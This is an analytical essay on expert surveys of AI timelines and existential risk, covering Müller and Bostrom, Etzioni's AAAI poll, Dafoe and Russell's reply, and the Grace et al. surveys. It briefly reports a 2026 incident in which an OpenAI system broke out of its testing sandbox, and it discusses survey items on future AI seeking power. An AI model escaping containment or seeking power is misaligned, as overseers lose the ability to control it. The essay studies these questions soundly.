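Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, describe a questionnaire they sent to about 550 people in 2012 and 2013. They defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Each respondent gave the years by which they thought HLMI would be 10, 50 and 90 per cent likely to exist. Each also divided 100 percentage points among five possible long-run effects of HLMI on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

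The years below are medians. The last two columns are average probabilities, and "bad outcome" combines the two worst options.

| Group | Answers | 10% | 50% | 90% | Bad outcome | Catastrophe alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and Theory of AI conference, Thessaloniki | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 35% | 18% |
| Artificial General Intelligence conferences, Oxford | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 36% | 24% |
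| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 (10%) | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 19% | 6% |
| 100 most-cited living AI authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 21% | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 31% | 18% |

Bostrom used the pooled dates on his slides in Puerto Rico, but those dates depend heavily on who answered. Two-thirds of the answers came from people at conferences that Müller or Bostrom had organised or hosted. The Oxford group supplied 72 of the 170 answers, and its members thought AI research should return to the goal of general intelligence. The pooled year for a 50 per cent chance was 2040, the same as the Oxford group's. The Greek association and the most-cited authors, the closest to a sample of ordinary AI researchers, both gave 2050. They also put the chance of an existential catastrophe at less than half the pooled figure.

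The two groups differed even more on what would happen after HLMI. Both were asked how likely machines were to far surpass people in most professions within two years of HLMI and within 30. The Oxford group's median answers were 15 and 90 per cent, and the most-cited group's were 5 and 50 per cent. Bostrom's expectation of a short gap between HLMI and superintelligence therefore had much more support among enthusiasts for general AI than among the field's most-cited authors.

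An 8 per cent chance of existential catastrophe is still alarming, but it is the average answer of only 29 people. The average doesn't show how much they agreed, since all of them might have said 8 per cent, or three might have said 77 per cent and the other 26 zero. In December 2014, Luke Muehlhauser's essay for the World Economic Forum presented this group's answers as what "AI scientists" expect, though 29 questionnaires are weak evidence for such a general claim.

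People who thought the subject silly may also have ignored the email, which named Bostrom and said the results would appear in his book. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had criticised AI for decades and had given a keynote talk in Thessaloniki, refused to answer "such a biased questionnaire" and called it a waste of time. To check whether people like him had skewed the results by not answering, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 people who had not replied and pressed them by personal email, and three then answered. The two from the most-cited group expected HLMI earlier than that group's median, so there was no sign that people who hadn't replied were more sceptical. But the other 25 still didn't reply, and anyone who felt as Dreyfus did would probably be among them. Müller and Bostrom admitted that the sample was too small for confidence, and said they wanted to "gauge the perception" of experts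 rather than produce reliable predictions.

### Etzioni's question

In March 2016, AAAI sent an anonymous survey on Etzioni's behalf to 193 of its Fellows, people elected for sustained contributions to the field. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the questionnaire quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked one question: "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Eighty Fellows answered. The last column of the table shows how far the result for each answer could move if all 113 Fellows who did not respond had chosen it, or if none had.

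| Answer | Fellows | Share of the 80 | Possible share of all 193 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0 | 0% | 0–59% |
| In the next 10–25 years | 6 | 7.5% | 3–62% |
| In more than 25 years | 54 | 67.5% | 28–87% |
| Never | 20 | 25% | 10–69% |

Etzioni added the last two rows to get 92.5 per cent, which BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence* reported as 92. He described anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon", then inferred "not a threat" from "not foreseeable". His article was first titled "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI Is a Threat to Humanity", and its web address still contains that title. The subtitle attributed this view to "the people who should really know".

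The magazine later renamed the article, which is now called "Most Experts Say AI Isn't as Much of a Threat as You Might Think". This title is milder but has the same fault, because nobody had asked the Fellows whether AI was a threat. For a while the title was "Are the Experts Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence?", a question that could not be answered from the survey either.

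Some readers drew a stronger conclusion than Etzioni had. A post on the blogging site Steemit, *Bostrom S.A.I.?*, said that most scientists in the field considered superintelligent AI fiction. But the post also reproduced Etzioni's chart, in which three-quarters of the Fellows said it would happen.

Etzioni also printed some of the Fellows' comments. One expected superintelligence to take "way, way, way more than 25 years", most likely centuries, "but not never". Another said that single-purpose programs could beat people, but that the world does not divide neatly into single-purpose problems. A third called Bostrom "a professional scare monger" and was tempted to call him the "Donald Trump" of AI.

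### Dafoe and Russell's reply

Dafoe and Russell began *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* with the book, which they wrote had made an impression because it explained why a superintelligent machine might do great harm and why people should start work on the problem early. Etzioni had not discussed that explanation. He had complained that Bostrom's main data on when human-level AI would arrive were opinion surveys, but the book's case does not depend on its arriving soon, as Bostrom says in his preface.

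Their main objection was to the subtitle of Etzioni's article, which implied that he had asked the experts about a threat to humanity and that Bostrom had not. In fact, Etzioni "did not ask anyone at all" about this, whereas Bostrom had asked the 100 most-cited researchers. More than half of those who replied saw at least a 15 per cent chance that the effect of HLMI would be bad or extremely bad.

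This objection is correct and invalidates the headline. The figure Dafoe and Russell offered in response is less solid. "More than half" of 29 may mean only 15 people, and the other 71 of the 100 most-cited researchers did not answer. If all 71 disagreed, as few as 15 of the 100 saw a danger that large. The figure also covers every bad outcome, including those far short of extinction. Dafoe and Russell criticised the design of Etzioni's survey without mentioning its higher response rate, 41 per cent against 29. AI Impacts lists their reply under another title, "Yes, the Experts Are Worried about the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence", which is a stronger claim than 29 answers can support.

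Dafoe and Russell also objected to how Etzioni treated distant dates. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's survey. Etzioni's reasoning therefore counted him among those who saw no threat, and would have counted Bostrom too, since Bostrom thought that experts generally gave too little weight to late dates. Dafoe and Russell asked whether people should also ignore catastrophic climate change because the worst of it is more than 25 years away. The comparison shows that distance alone is no reason to dismiss a danger, but it does not answer Ng's complaint that nobody yet knew how to do useful work on the danger from superintelligent AI.

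Sam Altman of OpenAI was publicly alarmed about superhuman AI in February 2015, but Fortune (2026) reports that he now remembers superintelligence at about that time as a distant dream, which he and his colleagues discussed over lunch without expecting to live to see it. If his memory is right, he is a counterexample to Etzioni's reading of the survey, because he could honestly have answered "more than 25 years" and Etzioni would have counted him as unworried.

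Dafoe and Russell also denied that people who point to a long-term risk are claiming it is imminent. They named Turing, Wiener, Good and Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI, and said that to their knowledge none of them had called superintelligence imminent. Their point is fair, but Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not arrive in the twentieth century, so readers who had seen earlier warnings come and go had some reason for impatience.

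Etzioni had argued that people who make gloomy predictions overlook the benefits of AI, such as fewer medical errors and car accidents. Dafoe and Russell called this nonsense. They argued that engineers who study how a nuclear power station might melt down are not overlooking cheap electricity, and that the prospect of it is no reason to stop. Bostrom expected enormous benefits if people solved the control problem.

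MIT Technology Review described Dafoe only as a professor at Yale, but FHI, Bostrom's institute, announced the reply on its website as the work of one of its research associates. Readers should have been told about this affiliation, although it doesn't affect whether the arithmetic is right.

Etzioni responded on 2 November. He apologised for printing the comparison with Trump and said that Bostrom had accepted his emailed apology. He thought the three of them agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, and that scientists should judge statements about the risk of AI by data. He still described his article as offering "unique data on this topic", but did not address the fact that his data were about dates, not risk. He wrote that "time will tell" on the remaining differences.

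### Whether the two surveys agree

Dafoe and Russell said that more than half of Bostrom's respondents gave a date more than 25 years away for a 50 per cent chance of HLMI. This was only narrowly true, because the pooled median was 2040, which was 27 or 28 years away when the respondents answered.

The claim is stronger for the most-cited group. Etzioni's 25-year period ends in March 2041. The median member of this group gave HLMI a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2050, and superintelligence a 50 per cent chance of following within 30 years. Multiplying these gives a 25 per cent chance of superintelligence by 2080, plus a little more in case HLMI arrives after 2050 and improves quickly. Medians from different questions don't combine exactly, but someone with roughly these beliefs would have told Etzioni "in more than 25 years", as two-thirds of the Fellows did.

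The surveys agree less on how many experts answer "never". A quarter of Etzioni's Fellows chose it, but only 7 of Müller and Bostrom's 170 respondents, or 4 per cent, said that HLMI would never become even 50 per cent likely. Etzioni asked about superintelligence, which is a higher bar than HLMI, and this explains part of the gap. People like Dreyfus may also have thrown the earlier questionnaire away. The answers to that questionnaire were themselves inconsistent, because about 18 per cent of respondents ticked a box to say that no research method would ever contribute to HLMI. Müller and Bostrom also reprinted a poll from a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, where 41 per cent of 123 people said machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence. The share of experts who say "never" evidently depends a great deal on who is asked and how the question is worded.

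This also weakens Dafoe and Russell's suggestion that Etzioni could as easily have used the headline "75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable". Fellows who expected superintelligence in more than 25 years did not necessarily think it inevitable. And because 113 of the 193 Fellows did not reply, the share of all Fellows who expected it at some point could be anywhere from 31 to 90 per cent, though those extremes are unlikely. The overall share for "never" would be about 40 per cent if the Fellows who did not reply were twice as likely to give that answer as those who replied, and about 18 per cent if they were half as likely.

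Etzioni's question also failed to record how sure each Fellow was, because it allowed only one answer. This defect matters more for judging risk. Suppose that the six who said "10–25 years" and the 20 who said "never" were all certain. The other 54 might each have seen a 40 per cent chance of superintelligence within 25 years but thought a later date more likely. The average chance across all 80 would then be about 35 per cent. If the 54 had each seen a 1 per cent chance, the average would be about 8 per cent. The published results would be the same in both cases, though most people would plan very differently for a 35 per cent chance than for an 8 per cent chance.

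One person's forecast can span a very wide range of dates. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for expecting very fast progress, has given superintelligence a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2027 and the same chance of arriving after 2195. Müller and Bostrom asked each respondent to name three years, which captured at least some of this uncertainty, and in that respect their survey was clearly better.

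Both surveys leaned towards older researchers. AAAI usually elects Fellows after at least ten years of contributions, and Müller and Bostrom described their most-cited authors as senior and older than the average academic. These people knew the AI winters well, but many had built their reputations on methods that deep learning was about to displace. Asked which research approaches were most likely to contribute to HLMI, 48 per cent of Müller and Bostrom's respondents chose cognitive science and 40 per cent chose neural networks.

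Etzioni's survey did show that hardly any of the Fellows who answered expected superintelligence soon. This was a useful reply to newspapers that wrote as though it were imminent, and a headline reporting that finding would have been accurate.

### Canaries

Etzioni preferred to judge progress by what machines could do. In 2016 he told the news site Inverse about a contest with a $50,000 award to build a program that could pass a New York science exam for 13- and 14-year-olds. No team scored above 60 per cent, even though the contest used only the multiple-choice questions. Three years later, his institute's program Aristo scored above 90 per cent on such questions, excluding those with diagrams.

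In 2020 he used this approach to argue about when to worry, in another article for MIT Technology Review, "How to Know If Artificial Intelligence Is About to Destroy Civilization". He proposed watching for signs that general AI was close, which he called canaries, after the birds that warned miners of gas. His canaries were machines that set up their own learning problems, fully self-driving cars, AI doctors, and limited versions of the Turing test, such as working out what "it" refers to in his sentence about the Styrofoam table. He thought the full Turing test, in which a machine passes for a person in conversation, would be passed too late to serve as a warning. He also thought AI was still decades away from the versatility of a five-year-old. Once one of the canaries appeared, he expected people to have ample time to design off switches and decide what limits to place on AI.

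He concedes more in this argument than in his 2016 headline, since a machine that poses no threat does not need red lines. The argument also makes his view testable, which is a strength. He rejected earlier preparation as a form of Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite loss should govern what people do. But his own survey does not support calling the chance tiny, since six of the 80 Fellows (7.5 per cent) expected superintelligence within 25 years. People routinely insure themselves against much less likely events.

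The canaries have not fallen in the order Etzioni expected. By 2023 chatbots could usually handle sentences like the Styrofoam one. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California San Diego, found that judges in five-minute text conversations mistook one chatbot, told to act like a person, for the human 73 per cent of the time. People still drive most cars themselves, so by this measure the sign Etzioni considered too late came before one that was supposed to give ample warning. A five-minute conversation is an easier test than the one he probably had in mind, and no catastrophe followed. But the order matters because his case for waiting assumed that people would recognise the early signs as early.

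Canaries of this kind, like the benchmarks Obama had in mind, measure what machines can do, not whether they have the right goals.

### Etzioni's present view

Etzioni is still sceptical of autonomous machines but now favours more outside control. In early 2026 he told GeekWire that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, were "power tools, but still tools". He disagreed with Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft, who had called AI a new digital species. He said an agent might save him an hour and a half on one request and produce garbage on a nearly identical one.

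Etzioni has argued with Max Tegmark of FLI for years. In 2017 they appeared together on the Seattle radio station KUOW, which introduced both as optimists. Etzioni said people were "really afraid now" and should not be, while Tegmark wanted people to pay more attention to the future they would like to have. Both feared AI weapons, especially in the hands of dictators.

They debated again in 2026, and Etzioni (2026) now called Tegmark a "doomer" in *Etzioni on AI*. They disagreed about an incident that summer in which an OpenAI system broke out of its sandbox, an isolated testing environment. One question was whether this was rogue AI or human error. In Bostrom's account, the two are compatible, because a machine goes wrong after people have made a mistake. Blaming human error does not make the next mistake less dangerous, though it does suggest that more careful people could have prevented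 the incident.

Etzioni and Tegmark agreed that companies cannot be left to regulate themselves, and that an AI system should have only the access it needs. The second point follows from Etzioni's old distinction between intelligence and autonomy. If an intelligent system is harmless because it cannot act on its own, someone has to keep it from gaining that ability.

### The date bands in 2026

The first answer period in Etzioni's survey, the next ten years, ended in March 2026. None of the 80 Fellows had chosen it, and they were right, because no system at that date was much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. This is little evidence of foresight, though, because a Fellow who saw a 20 per cent chance of superintelligence within ten years would also have chosen a later period.

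The second band runs from March 2026 to March 2041, and the most prominent forecasts now fall near its beginning. In July 2026, Altman said, "We are now, like, in the singularity", and added that this did not mean the end of the world. He sells AI, and the singularity is a looser idea than Bostrom's superintelligence. In November, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027. The reason given was that AI is speeding up AI research and might create a runaway loop, which is Bostrom's intelligence explosion.

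In *The Problem* (2024), MIRI's researchers say they would be uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. They expect an unprecedented catastrophe if it comes this decade.

Other experts give later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a panel's forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI here means a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all non-physical work, for at most five times the cost of a person. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happens, the median forecast for the year is 2050.

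In 2013, Müller and Bostrom's most-cited authors gave the same year, but they were answering a different question, so the match does not show that 13 years of progress left opinion unchanged. The panel's AGI has to beat a very good professional cheaply, whereas HLMI only had to match a typical worker at most jobs, at any price. The panel's numbers imply roughly a 40 per cent chance by 2050 (half of 80), against the earlier group's 50 per cent for an easier target. Neither figure is a forecast of superintelligence as Bostrom defined it, which would presumably come later.

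Some researchers distrust the early dates altogether. Fortune (2025) reported in March that many in the field saw company leaders' predictions as marketing spin. Altman had written that systems pointing towards AGI were "coming into view", and Dario Amodei, by then head of Anthropic, had said it could come as early as 2026. In April, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that people should think of AI as a technology like electricity or the internet. They accepted that such technologies can transform a society, but rejected the tendency among both optimists and pessimists to treat AI as a separate species that might become superintelligent. They cited Bostrom as an example of this view.

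## Surveys that asked researchers about the risk

Neither side in the 2016 dispute had good evidence of how dangerous AI researchers thought superintelligence would be. Etzioni had asked only about dates, and Dafoe and Russell relied on 29 answers. But Dafoe also belonged to a team, led by Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts, that had asked several hundred researchers about risk in May and June of that year. The team published the results too late for the dispute, in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017).

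### The 2016 survey

Grace's team wrote to 1,634 people who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 of them (21 per cent) replied. Half had worked in the field for about six years or less, so they were much earlier in their careers than Etzioni's Fellows or Müller and Bostrom's most-cited authors.

The team defined HLMI more strictly than Müller and Bostrom had, as machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The average forecast was a 10 per cent chance of HLMI within nine years and a 50 per cent chance within 45, by 2061. The median answer to the question worded most like Müller and Bostrom's was 2057.

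These dates depended heavily on the wording. Some respondents named the year by which HLMI would be 50 per cent likely, and their median answer was 40 years away. Others gave the chance of HLMI within 40 years, and their median answer was 30 per cent. Still others forecast when machines could do every occupation, after answering questions about particular jobs such as surgeon and truck driver. Their average forecast was 122 years, 77 years later than for HLMI, even though machines that can do every task can presumably do every job.

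For the question about risk, respondents were to assume that HLMI would exist at some point and divide 100 percentage points among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The median answers were 20 per cent for "extremely good", 25 for good on balance, 20 for neutral, 10 for bad on balance and 5 for "extremely bad", with human extinction given as the example. At least half of these researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5 per cent or more, which is hard to reconcile with Etzioni's first headline.

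They were less convinced by the intelligence explosion. The median respondent saw a 10 per cent chance that machines would be vastly better than people at all professions within two years of HLMI, and a 50 per cent chance within 30 years. Half thought the argument for an explosion was at least about as likely to be right as wrong, but few expected the sudden jump that Bostrom's "one chance" depends on.

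Grace and colleagues thanked Bostrom for inspiring their survey. Bostrom's institute, Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute supported it, and all three wanted more research on the risk. The team tried to keep these connections from affecting who replied by leaving the survey's content and goals out of the invitation.

### The verdict on Russell's argument

The survey also showed some respondents a shortened version of Russell's "Of Myths and Moonshine". AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) reprints the passage, which includes both premises, the point about variables missing from an objective, and the references to the genie and King Midas. These respondents then answered three questions, the second and third of which compared the problem Russell describes with other problems in AI. The table gives all the answers.

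| Does the argument point at an important problem? | How valuable is work on it today? | How hard is it? |
|---|---|---|
| Not a real problem: 11% | Much less valuable: 22% | Much easier: 7% |
| Not an important problem: 19% | Less valuable: 41% | Easier: 19% |
| Moderately important: 31% | As valuable: 28% | As hard: 42% |
| Very important: 34% | More valuable: 7% | Harder: 23% |
| Among the most important in the field: 5% | Much more valuable: 1.4% | Much harder: 10% |

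This survey is the best evidence from the period of what ordinary machine learning researchers thought of the argument, because everyone who answered had just read it, unlike many of the sceptics quoted in the press. After reading it in Russell's own words, only about one in nine respondents said there was no real problem, and 70 per cent thought the problem was at least moderately important. The format may have made them slightly more likely to agree, since the passage carried the name of a famous colleague and three of the five possible answers began with "yes".

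But 63 per cent thought that work on the problem was less valuable than work on other problems in AI, and only about 8 per cent thought it more valuable. Since 30 per cent denied that the problem was important, at least 33 per cent of respondents must have thought it important but less valuable to work on now than other problems.

The survey didn't ask why, but respondents could consistently call the problem moderately important, as 31 per cent did, and still rank it below the average problem that researchers choose to work on. The typical respondent expected HLMI in about 40 years, and may have agreed with Ng that nobody could do much about the problem yet. A third of respondents also thought it harder than other problems in AI, which is a reason to expect less from an early attempt. And respondents were comparing it with everything else the field might do, such as diagnosing diseases or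 making cars safer.

AI Impacts saw "broad support" in these figures for both the premises and the conclusions of AI safety arguments. That is fair for the premises, but the figures show much less support for Bostrom's and Russell's practical conclusion that work should start now.

In a separate question, the team asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research, compared with how much it already did. Five per cent said much less, 6 per cent less, 41 per cent about the same, 35 per cent more and 12 per cent much more. Nearly half therefore wanted more safety research, although fewer than one in ten put Russell's problem above the field's other problems. The team's definition of safety research included making systems easier to understand, proving software correct and studying policy, which many people who doubted the value of Russell's problem could support. The two questions also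 made different comparisons. If ten of every thousand AI researchers worked on safety, someone could want society to fund thirty and still think that the average problem in AI deserved more.

### Experts and the public

In early 2017 Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, checked whether Müller and Bostrom's early dates came from the enthusiasts in their sample. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh, 2017) used their definition of HLMI and compared three groups. The AI experts had published at one of two major AI conferences. The robotics experts had published at a leading robotics conference or were Fellows of a professional society. The non-experts were readers of The Conversation, a news site written by academics. They followed a link to the survey in an article about a program that had beaten top poker players.

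| Group | 10% chance of HLMI | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 AI experts | 2035 | 2061 | 2109 |
| 101 robotics experts | 2033 | 2065 | 2118 |
| 548 readers of The Conversation | 2026 | 2039 | 2060 |

Walsh's list of options ended at 2100, so the two later figures are rough. The readers' median for a 50 per cent chance was more than 20 years earlier than the experts', and almost the same as the 2040 that Müller and Bostrom had reported for their pooled sample. This supports Walsh's suspicion that researchers who specialise in general intelligence had made that sample's dates earlier.

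Grace's team noted that its median of 2057 was very close to Walsh's results and took this as a sign that its own were robust. The agreement is less impressive because Walsh set a much easier target for machines, which should have produced earlier dates. His dates may have been later than expected because he asked about HLMI only after respondents had judged which of 70 occupations machines might take over. Respondents in Grace's survey also gave much later dates when the questions were about particular jobs. The question order doesn't affect the gap between experts and readers, since both groups answered in the same order.

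Walsh didn't ask about danger, but his results support one of the sceptics' complaints, that the public expected human-level AI much sooner than most researchers did. Like LeCun and Jordan, Walsh worried about another AI winter, and wanted the field to do more to manage public expectations.

### The surveys of 2022 and 2023

Grace's team repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 and again in October 2023, with nearly all the same questions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 round, which covered six publication venues instead of two. The later journal version (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) compares all three rounds.

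| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| Year with a 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Median chance of an extremely good outcome | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Want more priority for safety research | 49% | 68% | 70% |
| Call Russell's problem very important or more | 39% | Similar to 2023 | 54% |
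| Call Russell's problem harder than others | 33% | Similar to 2023 | 57% |

(The 2016 paper's own breakdown gives 47 per cent for safety research, not 49.)

Researchers' opinions about safety and their predictions about dates changed at different times. Between 2016 and 2022, the predicted date for HLMI moved by one year, but the share of respondents who wanted more safety research rose by 19 points. That rise is far larger than chance would explain, even though only 167 people answered the question in 2016. Over the next year, ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out and the predicted date moved 13 years closer, but the share rose by only two points and the median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome did not change.

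Growing support for safety research therefore did not come mainly from a belief that HLMI was near. Perhaps papers like *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had made the subject respectable, or researchers had seen more systems exploit their objectives. Many respondents in 2022 had probably entered the field after 2016, and the surveys don't show whether newcomers held different views or established researchers changed their minds. The shift is larger than the percentages suggest, since respondents answered relative to the amount of safety research at the time, which was much greater in 2022 than in 2016.

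Respondents in 2023 rated work on Russell's problem higher than those in 2016 had, but they still did not generally think it was more valuable than work on other problems. How far off the expected date was can't fully explain this ranking, because the ranking stayed the same after that date moved 13 years earlier. In 2023, 57 per cent also thought the problem was harder than others, so researchers may have doubted that they could make progress on it.

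A new question in 2023 came close to testing Bostrom's claims separately. Respondents rated how likely it was that at least some of the most advanced systems of 2043 would have each of 11 traits. About 82 per cent thought such systems were likely to find unexpected ways to achieve their goals, a trait that includes harmless ingenuity as well as perverse instantiation. Taking actions to gain power was the only trait with a median answer below an even chance. Respondents therefore seem to have found instrumental convergence, which predicts this trait, the least convincing part of the case.

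Fifty-five per cent of them also said that the public's concerns about future risks came to a large extent or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. In 2016, 74 people had described the most important misunderstandings. Thirteen said that the public underestimates how far away general AI is at the current rate of progress, and 11 said that the public expects AI to control or fight us. A researcher could therefore complain about the coverage, as LeCun and Bengio did in 2015, and still give a one in 20 chance of disaster in an anonymous survey.

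### Who replied

The survey summarised in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024), on the Effective Altruism Forum, had a response rate of 15 per cent, so the views of those who didn't respond matter a great deal. One reader of the summary objected that researchers who weren't worried about AI may not have opened the survey.

In 2023, 58 per cent of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5 per cent or more. If these people were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, they made up about 41 per cent of all the researchers contacted, and the median estimate for that whole group was below 5 per cent. Correcting for a moderate bias would therefore lower the headline figure, but concern about the risk would still not be rare.

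Grace answered the objection in AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025). The invitation gave the survey's topic as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk. About 95 per cent of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people quit because of the questions about extinction. Respondents who had thought little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines still gave a median probability of 5 per cent for human extinction or something similarly bad. The result therefore can't be due to people already committed to AI safety, though they were probably keener to take part.

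This is good evidence against the simplest form of the objection. It doesn't cover people who had thought about the subject, dismissed it and now ignore any survey about the future, as Dreyfus ignored Müller and Bostrom's. In 2024 Grace asked people who had declined to take part why they had done so, and two of the 12 who replied objected partly to what such research might lead to. One of them objected that long-term risks get attention at the expense of other problems. Twelve replies from tens of thousands of people are too few to show how common this is.

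Senior researchers were also less likely to reply. In 2016 the respondents averaged about 2,700 citations and the non-respondents about 4,500. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) found that authors with more than 1,000 citations were 69 per cent as likely to take part as the average person contacted. Among the 2023 respondents, seniority made little difference to how likely they thought an extremely bad outcome was, so this imbalance probably matters less than it might seem.

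### What a median of 5 per cent means

A median, like the averages in Müller and Bostrom's survey, can hide wide disagreement. Suppose ten researchers give the chance of catastrophe as 0, 0, 0, 1, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 per cent. The median is 5 per cent, the same as if all ten had said 5, but the mean is about 16 per cent.

The real answers looked more like the spread-out group. In 2022 and 2023 the team also asked directly about AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and randomly assigned respondents different versions of the question. The last column shows the share of 2023 respondents who put the chance at 10 per cent or more.

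| Cause of extinction or disempowerment | Median, 2023 | Mean, 2022 | Mean, 2023 | 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 15.7% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 10% | 20.5% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 5% | Not asked | 14.4% | 41% |

It is therefore misleading to say that researchers think there is a 5 per cent chance of extinction. Nearly half saw a chance of at least one in ten, while many others thought the danger tiny or non-existent. The mean, which is about three times the median, is the better figure for someone who considers each respondent equally likely to be right, but someone who suspects that the highest answers are careless has reason to prefer the median. The disagreement also suggests that no argument or evidence had persuaded the field either way.

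The answers are also inconsistent. People asked about extinction from losing control of AI gave higher figures than people asked about extinction from AI in general, even though losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. Naming a specific cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine. Small differences in these figures between surveys or question wordings therefore mean very little.

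A different answer format can change estimates much more. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* cites a 2023 study in which members of the public estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100. Those who answered in percentages had a median of 5 per cent. Others answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. Their median was roughly 1 in 15 million, about 750,000 times smaller.

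Grace doubted that this undermined the researchers' answers, because a person who meant one in a million would type 0 or 1 per cent, not 5, and because respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave figures similar to or slightly higher than everyone else's. These arguments make it unlikely that most respondents meant a minuscule probability, but they don't show that 5 per cent is a considered estimate. Some respondents may just have meant "unlikely, but I can't rule it out".

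The outcome is also vague. Grace acknowledged that "extremely bad" covers more than extinction, and that some respondents wrote about other disasters. The 2016 question did not specify a cause, so a respondent might have been thinking of dictators or engineered viruses instead of a machine with a badly specified goal. Respondents also had to assume that HLMI would exist. Someone who answered 5 per cent, but thought HLMI had only a 50 per cent chance of ever arriving, would put the overall risk from it at 2.5 per cent.

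Other surveys have produced different figures. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), by Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, reports a 2019 survey that put much the same question to authors from the same two conferences as in 2016. The median probability its 524 respondents gave for an extremely bad outcome was 2 per cent. In a 2022 study, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 per cent among AI experts but 0.38 per cent among superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a group of AI forecasters, three-quarters of whom put the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10 per cent. Many of them were young professionals whose views are common in the AI safety community.

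AI researchers know the technology better than superforecasters do, but they have no special skill at forecasting. In 2023 they gave a 50 per cent chance that AI would be able to prove theorems worth publishing in top mathematics journals within 22 years, yet in 2026 Wooldridge's panel already counted mathematics among the fields that AI was transforming. The researchers' estimates of the chance of catastrophe are better evidence of what they believe than of how likely a catastrophe is. The surveys are still enough to refute the claim that the experts see no threat, because that claim is about what experts believe.

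### Slowing down

The 2023 survey also asked what pace of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35 per cent chose a slower pace, 27 per cent the current one and 38 per cent a faster one. Evidently, researchers could want more safety research without wanting slower progress, as the signatories of the 2015 open letter did.

Grace ran a fourth round in 2024, but AI Impacts still described its results as "coming soon" in October 2025. A different survey suggests that opinion has since moved. Sandle (2026) reported in November, in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, that more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. The 2023 question was about what would make people optimistic, not what anyone should do, and stopping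 was not one of the possible answers, so the difference between the two figures only roughly indicates how many researchers have changed their minds.
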